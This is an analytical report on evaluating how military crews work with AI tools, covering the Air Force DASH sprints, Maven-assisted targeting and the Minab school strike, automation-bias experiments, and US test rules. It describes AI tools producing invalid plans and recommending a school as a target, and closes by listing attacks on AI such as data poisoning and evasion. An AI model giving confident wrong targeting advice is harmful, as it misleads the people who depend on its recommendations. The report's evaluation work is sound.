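The nurses' task resembles some military work. An imagery analyst or an air defence operator also judges distant events from data on a screen, often with a machine's conclusion displayed beside the data. But the experiment differs from military operations in several ways, and not all of these differences have the same implications for military teams.

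Most participants were students, and professionals might be better at spotting a prediction that does not fit the data. The engineers accounted for clinical experience in their analysis and report that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. However, twelve licensed nurses are too few to show whether professionals do better. Even if all twelve had resisted the misleading predictions, the results would have been compatible with a problem that affects one professional in five.

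Participants saw only ten cases, which gave them little time to learn the tool's faults. Over months of use, a crew could learn where the tool fails or stop checking it, so the harm could shrink or grow. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments on this question.

Participants also had no teammates. A colleague with another source of information might have caught the mistake, but colleagues looking at the same red bar might only have made each other more confident. Tests of individuals cannot reveal misunderstandings between teammates, such as the one behind the F/A-18 shootdown.

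Finally, nobody was trying to deceive the nurses. The most misleading predictions may be rare in a hospital, but an enemy can cause them on purpose, so the results for those predictions deserve more weight in a military evaluation.

The experiment is good evidence that a misleading prediction can make people perform worse than they would without AI, even on cases within their ability. It is weak evidence about how large the effect would be in a trained crew. It provides no evidence about how quickly a crew would recover, because each case ended with a rating and the patient's condition did not change in response.

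### Military uses of the method

There is little public evidence of military use. Morey and Rayo report that their laboratory has applied the method in healthcare and intelligence analysis. The laboratory's notice, CSEL's *Joint Activity Testing*, mentions a 2021 poster covering four domains. Intelligence analysis is the closest of these to defence, but neither description includes results. Ohio State's page for industry lists AI-supported tactical operations as a possible application.

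The Pentagon has funded related work. DARPA's *EDGE* describes a programme, now complete, to create and test displays that help operators adapt a system in "off-nominal" situations. DARPA wanted designers to measure situation awareness and not just reduce workload, since a display that hides information can make an operator's job easier but leave them unprepared for a surprise. In 2022 a team led by Raytheon BBN won an 18-month contract under the programme, according to SpaceDaily's *Raytheon Intelligence and Space to improve human machine teaming* (2022). Part of the team's work was to apply the theory of graceful extensibility, which concerns how systems adapt when surprises push them to their limits. Morey and colleagues had used the same theory in a 2020 paper on analysing joint performance.

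Mile Two, a company in Dayton, Ohio, was a member of the Raytheon team. It now offers the Pentagon a platform called JADE (Joint Activity Design Evaluation) for evaluating people, autonomous systems and their surroundings together before the military makes a major investment. The name and purpose are close to those of Joint Activity Testing, but the company does not mention that method or give any results. None of this is a published joint activity test of a military crew, so defence buyers have to rely mainly on the civilian results. McCarthy, whose review predates the nurse experiment, judged the laboratory's work promising but "not yet definitive".

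### The engineers' rules and the cost of following them

Morey, Rayo and Woods propose three rules for testing AI before anyone uses it in safety-critical work:

1. Test the AI together with people.
2. Use a range of challenging cases in which the AI excels, struggles and fails, and consider the results for each separately.
3. Do not rely on patches alone to make a system safe. Help the people who use it to recognise unexpected failures and recover from them.

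The nurse experiment directly supports the first two, which the journal article sets out as minimum requirements. The third rests on the engineers' argument that no test can cover every situation, so some faults will remain after every known one has been patched, and a patch can introduce new ones. This argument is correct, but a fault that testers have found is usually still worth fixing. The experiment also did not test any way of helping people to recover, so it does not show which kind of help would work.

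The engineers say that every joint activity test they have run has revealed significant vulnerabilities in technologies that had looked impressive on their own. Some organisations used the findings to decide whether to accept, reject or invest more in a technology. But a test that deliberately includes an AI's worst errors is likely to find some vulnerability in almost any technology, so a buyer also needs to know how large and how frequent the losses would be.

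The engineers say the method is more expensive and slower than automated tests of an algorithm, and that it takes considerable planning and expertise. They are developing software to prepare test cases faster, and a guide to simpler analyses that testers without much statistical training could do. They hope this will let designers run tests early, before changes to the AI become too costly.

Measurement can also continue after a system enters service. McCarthy describes a companion method, Joint Activity Monitoring, and favours collecting data from deployed systems without interrupting their users. This could provide many more cases than a laboratory and would help to detect changes after a software update. The data are harder to interpret, because the right answer is often unknown at the time and evaluators cannot observe what the same crew would have done without the AI.

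Recruiting participants is another obstacle. The nurse experiment, funded by the American Nurses Foundation, recruited 462 participants because the engineers connected it to a teaching activity in a nursing course. Military schools could recruit trainees in the same way, but a test with experienced crews would take them away from their duties.

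## The US Air Force's battle management experiments

The US Air Force keeps its early tests of AI short so that working crews can take part. Since 2025 it has run two-week experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons, solve simulated command problems first without AI and then with AI tools that programmers have just written. Crews made decisions much faster with the tools, and in one sprint the best tool's plans were valid twice as often as people's. But most of the published figures cover only the software, and none shows how crews responded when it was wrong.

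### How a sprint works

Each DASH focuses on one kind of decision. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* explains that each one comes from the Transformational Model, the Air Force's division of command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025) gives the schedule for DASH 1. On the first day, programmers would watch a crew fight a simulated battle without AI. They would then have about a week to write software, with advice from battle managers, before crews used it in the final three days. The laboratory wanted to know how many decision opportunities the team noticed or missed, how fast and accurate its decisions were, and how confident the operator was in them. It also wanted to know what technical requirements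 to set for future software.

### DASH 1: choosing an action

In an April 2025 experiment, American and Canadian battle managers worked out which actions were possible, permitted and desirable for each object on the battlefield, such as attacking an enemy or resupplying a friendly unit. Four companies and a team of military programmers wrote software tools for this work. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official Air Force account, reports that the crews faced "similar but not identical" scenarios with and without the tools.

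With the tools, the average decision took a seventh of the time. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". If that means an equal error rate, the software also produced three times as many invalid solutions, which somebody would have to find. For example, if people alone produced eight valid solutions and two invalid ones, the software would produce 24 valid and six invalid.

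### DASH 2: choosing a weapon

In July 2025, crews had to find the best available weapon for each target. This can be complicated because an attack may need weapons from two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence and a data link between them. Six companies and a military team wrote tools that ranked the options, often with reasons for the ranking.

The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people alone, with similar accuracy. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The organisers estimated that one change to an algorithm, perhaps a third company's, would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

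Even if 90% of the options were valid, a list of 300 would include 30 invalid ones. Nobody has time to check 300 options, so the validity of the few at the top matters most, but the published results do not cover it.

Officials also gave very different figures for speed. Major General Robert Claude said that the AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds while people produced three in 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that this made the AI about 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that leads the sprints, reported a sixteenfold gain in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The officers may have been measuring different things.

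The time that matters to a commander ends when somebody has checked a plan and chosen it. If the software took eight seconds and an officer then spent two minutes checking its plan, the team would be about seven times faster than people who took 16 minutes.

Checking is necessary because, as Claude acknowledged, some of the plans would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives Claude's example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. To catch that error, an officer would have to know both the weather and how the weapon finds its target.

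### DASH 3: making a plan

In September 2025, American, Canadian and British crews planned whole operations. A bomber attack, for example, might also need refuelling, surveillance, a cyber operation and other aircraft to suppress air defences. The crews took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tools reached 97%, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

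The gap is large, but in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund described several ways the conditions favoured the software. The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to work with unclassified substitutes for their usual data and remember about 20 pages of briefing material. The AI received the same material, but the company behind the 97% tool had first standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use.

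The 48% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how well battle managers plan familiar operations. It is more relevant to war, when crews may well face problems they have not trained for. The scenarios included standard tasks, such as planning an airstrike, and unusual ones, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. Publishing separate results for each type would show whether the AI helped more with standard or unusual tasks.

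Reporting only the best result also overstates the software's performance. Suppose seven tools each produced 30 plans, with an 85% chance of getting each one right. By luck alone, the best of the seven would score about 93% on average. This effect is too small to explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but a buyer would still want to see the other tools' scores.

Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations (incorrect or irrelevant output) in DASH 3, but about 3% of the best tool's plans failed the Air Force's validity test. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

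### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the decisions from the three earlier sprints in one experiment, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). One company's tool recommended actions, a second company's matched weapons to those actions, and a third's built the plans. Members of the Space Force joined the crews. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that, according to one captain, a task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and with the AI they could do five or six.

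Linking tools creates a new way to fail, because each tool builds on the previous one's output. If each of the three were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time. Published accounts do not give an error rate for the whole sequence. Ohlund described only "initial trends" in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, because the analysis was still under way.

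Another DASH, in July 2026, covered how to position and supply forces, including how to respond to an enemy's counter-moves, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Call 02 DASH* (2026). A member of the Space Force led the crew. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that good human-machine teaming can free up an operator's attention, but gives no figures.

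### Separating the software from the team

| Experiment | People without AI | Software alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | No absolute figures | More than twice as many problems answered, three times as many valid solutions | Decisions seven times faster |
| DASH 2 | Three plans in 16 minutes | Recommendations in under ten seconds, 30 times more options | No figure for quality |
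| DASH 3 | 48% of plans valid, about 19 minutes each | 97% valid for the best tools, under a minute | No figures |
| MASH, May 2026 | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | No figures | Five or six tasks in the same time, by one officer's estimate |
| DASH, July 2026 | No figures | No figures | No figures |

The only measured result for people working with AI is the sevenfold gain in speed in DASH 1. No figure has been published for any sprint on how often people working with AI made the right decision. In DASH 3, officers using the best tool could have scored above its 97% by catching its remaining errors, or below it by rejecting or spoiling good plans. The civilian experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled make a lower score a real possibility.

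The Air Force may already have the data. The final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared people with and without AI on speed, quantity and quality, and the laboratory's human performance specialists collected data on workload and teamwork. They also analysed workload data in July 2026, according to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*.

### How fair the comparisons were

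A weakness in the design of DASH 1 and DASH 2 is that crews worked without AI first and with it last, so they had more practice by the time they used the tools. Practice probably mattered more than usual because the battle managers were learning to use unfamiliar Navy, Army and space systems. The extra practice could explain part of the sevenfold gain in speed, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

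Testers normally control for practice effects by having half the crews start with the AI, but this is impossible when the software has not yet been written. They could instead repeat the unaided run at the end, with a new scenario, to measure how much the crews' unaided performance had improved. The published schedule for DASH 1 did not include such a run.

Crews also had unusual support. The tools in DASH 1 needed little training, but programmers often sat beside the battle managers in DASH 2 and directly behind them in MASH. A crew at war could not ask the programmer what a strange recommendation meant. Two weeks with a changing tool also do not show how people would use a stable one after months of practice.

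Other questions remain open because the Air Force has not published the answers:

- How many people took part? Without this, and the number of plans they made, nobody outside can tell how precise the results are. If people in DASH 3 made 25 plans, for example, 48% would mean 12 valid ones, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 28% to 69%.
- In what order did crews use the different tools? Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the organisers rotated operators of varying experience through DASH 3, in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. Rotation could prevent any one tool from always benefiting from the most practice, but only if the organisers balanced the order.
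- Who decided which plans were valid? In DASH 3 it was the Air Force, but the number of judges, their criteria and whether they knew which plans came from AI are not public. In MASH, the operators evaluated tools that they had helped to improve.

### Which non-normal conditions crews faced

Crews in the sprints had to work quickly, handle many tasks at once and solve unfamiliar problems. In DASH 3, some had to move aircraft from a damaged base, and in July 2026 the rules of engagement changed during the scenario.

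The simulation for DASH 3 could not fully represent weather, so staff told the crews about effects such as closed airfields. If the tools did not receive this information, they may have recommended plans that the crews knew were impossible. Counting how often the crews noticed such plans would have directly measured calibrated reliance, but no such count is public.

In DASH 2, some AI tools also made unplanned mistakes, such as giving inaccurate results or failing to recognise a message. The programmers could use these errors to improve their software, but the published accounts do not report whether battle managers caught them or how long it took.

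No public account mentions a deliberately introduced AI error, a lost connection, an enemy feeding the AI false data or a tired crew. The organisers may have included some of these without reporting it. Ohlund plans to give crews more ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These would be more realistic, but judges would find it harder to agree on which decisions were right.

### The organisers' case for short sprints

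The organisers work this way because they want to find out what software to buy before committing to it. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts the sprints, also wanted the Air Force to tell companies what it needs instead of waiting for them to guess. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the Transformational Model, acknowledged that "we're not professional scientists" but said they were trying to use the scientific method.

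Sprints put programmers in contact with users before either side has invested much. If a battle manager points out a missing factor in the morning, the programmer may be able to add it the same day. Patriot crews, by contrast, went to war with errors that testers had been reporting for years. Mistakes made in a sprint also cost little money. For the July 2026 sprint, the laboratory offered companies up to $36,000 each, about $216,000 in total, excluding the cost of military staff and facilities.

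Using unclassified data makes the scenarios less realistic, but it lets companies and allies take part without waiting months for security approval. The experiments also have an advantage over most laboratory experiments because the participants are the people who would use the tools. However, a press release is a poor substitute for a full report of the results.

Claude said that two weeks is too short to build software for real operations. The sprints are best understood as early developmental testing. They are a good way to find which tools deserve more work, but they do not show that a crew can safely depend on one.

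### How a sprint could test recovery

A sprint already has a simulator, working crews, an unaided baseline and specialists who can measure workload. What it lacks is a reliable supply of AI errors. If a tool that is right 97% of the time offered one plan for each of 20 problems, there would be a 54% chance that the crew never saw a bad one. To test recovery, the organisers would need to make a few additions:

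- Stop changing the software for the last few days, and send the programmers out of the room.
- Let each crew use the tool successfully for long enough to rely on it, then put one plausible error at the top of the list. The infrared weapon in cloudy weather would do well.
- In a separate run, shut the tool down halfway through a task, so that the crew has to finish the plan by hand.
- Record when the crew notices each problem, whether it identifies the cause, and how long it takes to produce a valid plan. Have an unaided crew solve the same problem for comparison.

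A single sprint would provide few first failures, but the Air Force holds several sprints a year. If each of six sprints exposed four new crews to the same kind of error, the Air Force would have 24 first failures to study. Because the tools would differ between sprints, the combined results would reveal more about how battle managers handle AI errors in general than about the safety of any one product.

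## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

Five months after the third Las Vegas sprint, US forces went to war with AI tools that help with many of the same decisions. From 28 February 2026, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System to choose and strike targets in Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A strike on the first day hit a primary school in the town of Minab. Press accounts variously blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and the Pentagon has not published the findings that might establish the cause.

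### What Maven does and what people do

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to military intelligence, and the software company Palantir is now its main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the system puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on a single map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

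CSIS worked out the division of labour from Pentagon demonstrations, Palantir documents and interviews:

| Stage | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Marks possible targets in video and satellite images | Confirm or reject the marks |
| Interpreting | Answers questions in ordinary language, finds patterns in thousands of detections, suggests courses of action | Judge what the enemy is doing and what matters |
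| Matching | Ranks aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | Choose one |
| Striking | Passes on the order and shows the result | Give the order |

Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, interpreted the data, but accounts differ on how much it contributed to targeting. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. According to The Decoder, a technology news site summarising other newspapers, Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Maven also recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for a strike.

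The difference matters for testing because the nurse experiment suggested that a finished answer can mislead people more than highlighted data can. A ranked target with coordinates and a legal assessment is much closer to a finished answer than a point of interest on a map is.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Public accounts do not describe how this human review worked during the war, including how many people checked each target and what they could see.

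Most of the published evidence for Maven is about speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using it matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no error rates to support this. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm increased after the AI was introduced. The timing alone does not show that AI caused the increase.

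### One target every 86 seconds

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds across the whole force. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of 342 a day, or about one every four minutes. Vision of Humanity attributes a similar number to Central Command but counts targets instead of strikes, and one target may take several strikes.

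It would be wrong to conclude that somebody had 86 seconds to check each target, because many people can check targets at the same time. The average time for each review is

(reviewers on duty × time available) / (targets × reviews per target)

If one person had reviewed all 1,000 targets during those 24 hours, they would have had 86 seconds for each target. With 20 reviewers always on duty, the number in the exercise cell, one reviewer could have spent 29 minutes on each target. If three of them had to check every target separately, each check could have lasted just under ten minutes. With 200 reviewers and one check per target, each check could have lasted almost five hours.

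The time available is also unknown, because staff can prepare a target long before anyone strikes it. Twenty reviewers spreading the same work over the previous 30 days could have spent more than 14 hours on each target. At least some preparation happened in advance, since analysts had reviewed the building in Minab several times before the war.

Even an average review time would not show whether the reviews were adequate, because staff may spend days on a command bunker and a few seconds on the last warehouse on a long list. Investigators would need to know when each reviewer opened each target, what the reviewer looked at and how often reviewers rejected a target. A system that handles every step from detection to strike could record all of this.

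A faster pace leads to more mistakes, even if each review is as careful as before. Suppose one target in 1,000 is a civilian building and reviewers catch 90% of these. Among 13,000 targets there would be 13 such buildings, and reviewers would miss one or two. If haste reduced the catch rate to 50%, they would miss six or seven.

### The school in Minab

A UN mission reported that the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school killed 157 people and cited grounds to believe it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other death counts range from about 150 to 175. At least 123 of the dead were children.

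The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside the base's perimeter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying the Washington Post's analysis of satellite images, reported that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. Air Force Times reported that the school also had a website and was active on social media.

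The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the base next door on the same day, and pictures of fragments are consistent with a Tomahawk. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible.

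It is still unclear why the school was on a target list. Most accounts rely on unnamed officials, some of whom may have reasons to blame or defend the software.

Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation. Reuters (2026) reported in March, citing two sources, that old targeting data might be the cause. The Decoder, citing American newspapers, reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The building came up for review several times, but no one corrected the database, and the images in use were seven years old.

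Three people told CNN that the software for developing targets contained alerts about old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck that intelligence because of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

The case against the AI comes mainly from a Bloomberg investigation published in September, which cited officials involved in the Pentagon's review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises Bloomberg as reporting that investigators found over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts. That is a weaker claim than the headline. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

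In March, however, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they thought was a common human mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's report of alerts in the software, unless the people who saw the alerts were not the people who approved the target.

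These explanations can all be partly true. A database can hold an old record, software can turn it into a recommendation, and a person can approve it. A finding that "a human made the final decision" would not show what the AI contributed, so investigators would have to ask what the same staff would have done with the same file and no recommendation. If they would have approved the target anyway, Maven passed on an error that it did not create. If they would have asked for a new image, the recommendation made a difference. It is also possible that the recommendation itself persuaded nobody, but the number of targets left too little time to question any of them.

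Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human did make the final decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. In November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described the company as giving new attention to civilian protection.

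More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target. The Pentagon opened a further investigation that month and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the results on 13 July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

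### Whether approval is enough

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported their concern that targeting could move faster than people can check it. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other research organisations. None came from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was more useful for its arguments than for new facts about the war.

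The witnesses' argument is sound but limited. Some Patriot operators approved engagements of misidentified tracks in 2003, but speed alone does not show that approval has become a formality, for the same reason that the 86-second figure does not measure review time.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), a bill from July, would require operators, for five years, to verify an AI system's targets with a secondary source. The check would help only if the second source is independent of the first. Suppose each source wrongly labels 10% of civilian buildings as military. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 1% of the buildings. If the second source copied its labels from the same old database as the first, both will be wrong about 10%, and the operator will be more confident than before. A test of the rule would therefore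 need some cases in which two sources agree because they share an error.

### Experiments on wrong advice

No published experiment has tested how often Maven's users accept a bad target. The closest evidence comes from two survey experiments in which people identified aircraft.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested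 or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

The main result is that participants with a moderate background in AI changed their answers after AI advice most often. They did so 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for participants with the lowest background scores and 16% for those with the highest. The score combines knowledge, familiarity and experience. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot have learned its limits.

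The rise is better supported than the fall. For a background score *b* between 0 and 1, the fitted curve adds 1.289*b* − 1.547*b*² to the log-odds that a person switches, which peaks at a score of about 0.42. The 16% corresponds to a score of 1, but the highest score among the participants was 0.86, where the curve gives about 19%. The most experienced participants, of whom there were few, therefore seem to have switched about as often as complete novices.

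Someone who changes a wrong answer after good advice has used the AI well, so a switch is not necessarily an error. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This is more direct evidence of calibrated reliance than the curve. But Horowitz and Kahn could not randomly assign AI background, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result. It would be premature to expect the same gain from an AI course for targeting staff.

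For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier cases, where participants could see enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the civilians.

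This is encouraging, but military training may not be the reason. The cadets got 77% correct in practice, while the civilians got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. People who can do a task themselves need less advice. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

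Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that this was more common than accepting bad advice. The count does not seem to support that conclusion. The cadets had 516 easier trials with AI advice, and the advice should have been correct in about half, or 258. The article classifies 229 of these as rejections, which is 89%. Cadets who answered correctly about three-quarters of the time could not have disagreed with correct advice that often. The figure apparently includes cadets who had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. Testers of military crews should count a rejection only when the person and the AI disagreed.

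Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6% for the other adviser), whereas the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Considering a system's test record is sensible, but in this experiment the "well tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other, so the cadets' extra trust in it was unwarranted. Officers who respond to test results in this way need the tests to be good.

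Bad advice was probably easier to resist in both experiments than it would be in a targeting cell. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the recommendation, while a Maven user may see the recommendation first. The advice was also wrong about half the time. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which the West Point article cites, found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Participants also never had to notice a target that the AI had failed to mark.

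Neither experiment used a language model. Kane and Chaudhry warn that articulate recommendations, with precise coordinates and ranked targets, could make operators defer too much. This is plausible because a well-written explanation can make a guess look like the result of an investigation, but their article argues the point without measuring the effect. The model may also change before crews get used to it. The Pentagon has cleared other companies' models for its classified networks, and its strategy calls for adopting new models within 30 days of release.

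### What an evaluation should vary

A test of a targeting team could present simulated target files with known answers and vary five things:

- The age of the data. Some files should contain a record that was once correct and no longer is, such as a barracks that has become a clinic. The date should sometimes be easy to see and sometimes take two or three steps to find. Testers can then record whether reviewers look for it and ask for a new picture.
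- Conflict between sources. In some files a note or a recent image should contradict the database. Testers should put some of the conflicting evidence on the main screen and some in a separate tool, as with the analyst's note about Minab, because people cannot weigh evidence that never reaches them.
- Volume. A reviewer might check 20 files in a shift or 60. Most should be valid targets, so that reviewers have the usual reasons to expect the next one to be valid too.
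- Time pressure. This is different from volume, because a long list can come with a generous deadline and a short one with a tight deadline. Reviewers might have two minutes for each file or eight. Even 60 files at eight minutes each would fit into an eight-hour shift.
- The wording of wrong recommendations. The same wrong target could appear as bare coordinates for some reviewers and with a fluent paragraph of reasons for others. Any difference in acceptance would then be due to the presentation.

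Testers should also combine these factors. A reviewer may find the old date despite a persuasive paragraph if given eight minutes, or in two minutes if there is no paragraph to read. Two levels of each factor give 32 combinations. A well-chosen 16 of these are enough to estimate the effect of each factor and of every pair, provided that the combined effects of three or more factors are small.

Each combination also needs a baseline in which people review files without the AI's recommendations. People could not do the whole job by hand at Maven's pace, but they can review a sample. Comparing their approvals with and without recommendations would show how many bad targets people approve because the file was misleading, and how many more they approve because the AI recommended them.

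## Official test rules in the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain both require defence programmes to consider how people and AI work together. The most relevant US rule requires operational testers to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. But neither country sets a pass mark, a minimum number of users or a list of non-normal scenarios that crews must face.

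Some official documents are binding and others are only advice. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals state what the department requires, while guidebooks explain in detail how practitioners can meet those requirements.

### What the US manual requires

The main binding document on operational testing of AI is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024. It also covers live-fire testing, which checks how well a system survives attack and how much damage its weapons do.

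Testers must evaluate "human-machine integration", and two parts of this concern non-normal operations. One is how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, "including when the system exits the expected performance envelope". The other is whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome. Testers could check the first by pausing a simulation as fog closes in and asking the operator what the AI will do next. Checking the second usually requires failure injection.

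These rules would have helped with Patriot, whose testers treated soldiers' performance as a support issue. Under the manual, the judgment of whether a system is operationally effective depends partly on evidence about human-machine integration, so a system could not be judged effective just for hitting missiles. Testers must also evaluate the instructions and resources users receive. However, the manual does not require anyone to correct a weakness in training, which was the other half of the Patriot problem.

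Some of the manual's measures are less useful because they might not reveal that a crew is falling behind. The manual defines workload as how much work the system can handle, not as the mental demand on the operator, and response time as how quickly the system responds. Elsewhere it calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators", which gives testers a basis for measuring mental workload.

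The manual also lists "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system" as something to evaluate. Confidence alone is not enough, since Patriot crews had plenty of it, but the manual does not specifically require testers to check whether users' reliance is calibrated or to measure an unaided baseline. A programme could therefore satisfy the human-machine clauses without finding out whether its crews would do better unaided.

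### Simulation, attacks and test data

Each programme's test strategy must include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. It must also describe the simulations that will support this work and the testing of "infrequent and dangerous conditions". Testers must combine live systems with simulations to explore failures that would be unsafe to create for real.

The manual allows three kinds of simulation: live, in which real people use real equipment; virtual, in which real people use simulators; and constructive, in which the people are simulated too. Constructive simulation can run a lost-link scenario thousands of times overnight, but it cannot show how a real crew would respond, because the simulated crew does whatever the programmers assumed. The manual does not specify which kind to use for dangerous conditions, so a programme could run nearly all of its failure scenarios without real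 people.

Test plans must also account for conditions that could push a system outside its expected limits, such as corrupted data. Testers are supposed to do this by choosing cases "within the specific performance envelope(s)", which, read literally, would let them approach the edge of the envelope without crossing it. The clause is better read as requiring tests both inside and outside the envelope, because testers cannot evaluate how well users predict a system that has left its envelope unless some tests take it there.

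The only fixed list of non-normal conditions is in the rules for live-fire testing, which must include four kinds of attack on the AI:

- Data poisoning, in which an enemy manipulates the data used to train or test the AI.
- Evasion, in which an enemy deceives the AI into giving wrong results.
- Interrogation, in which an enemy questions the AI to obtain information.
- Extraction, in which an enemy retrieves specific information from its data.

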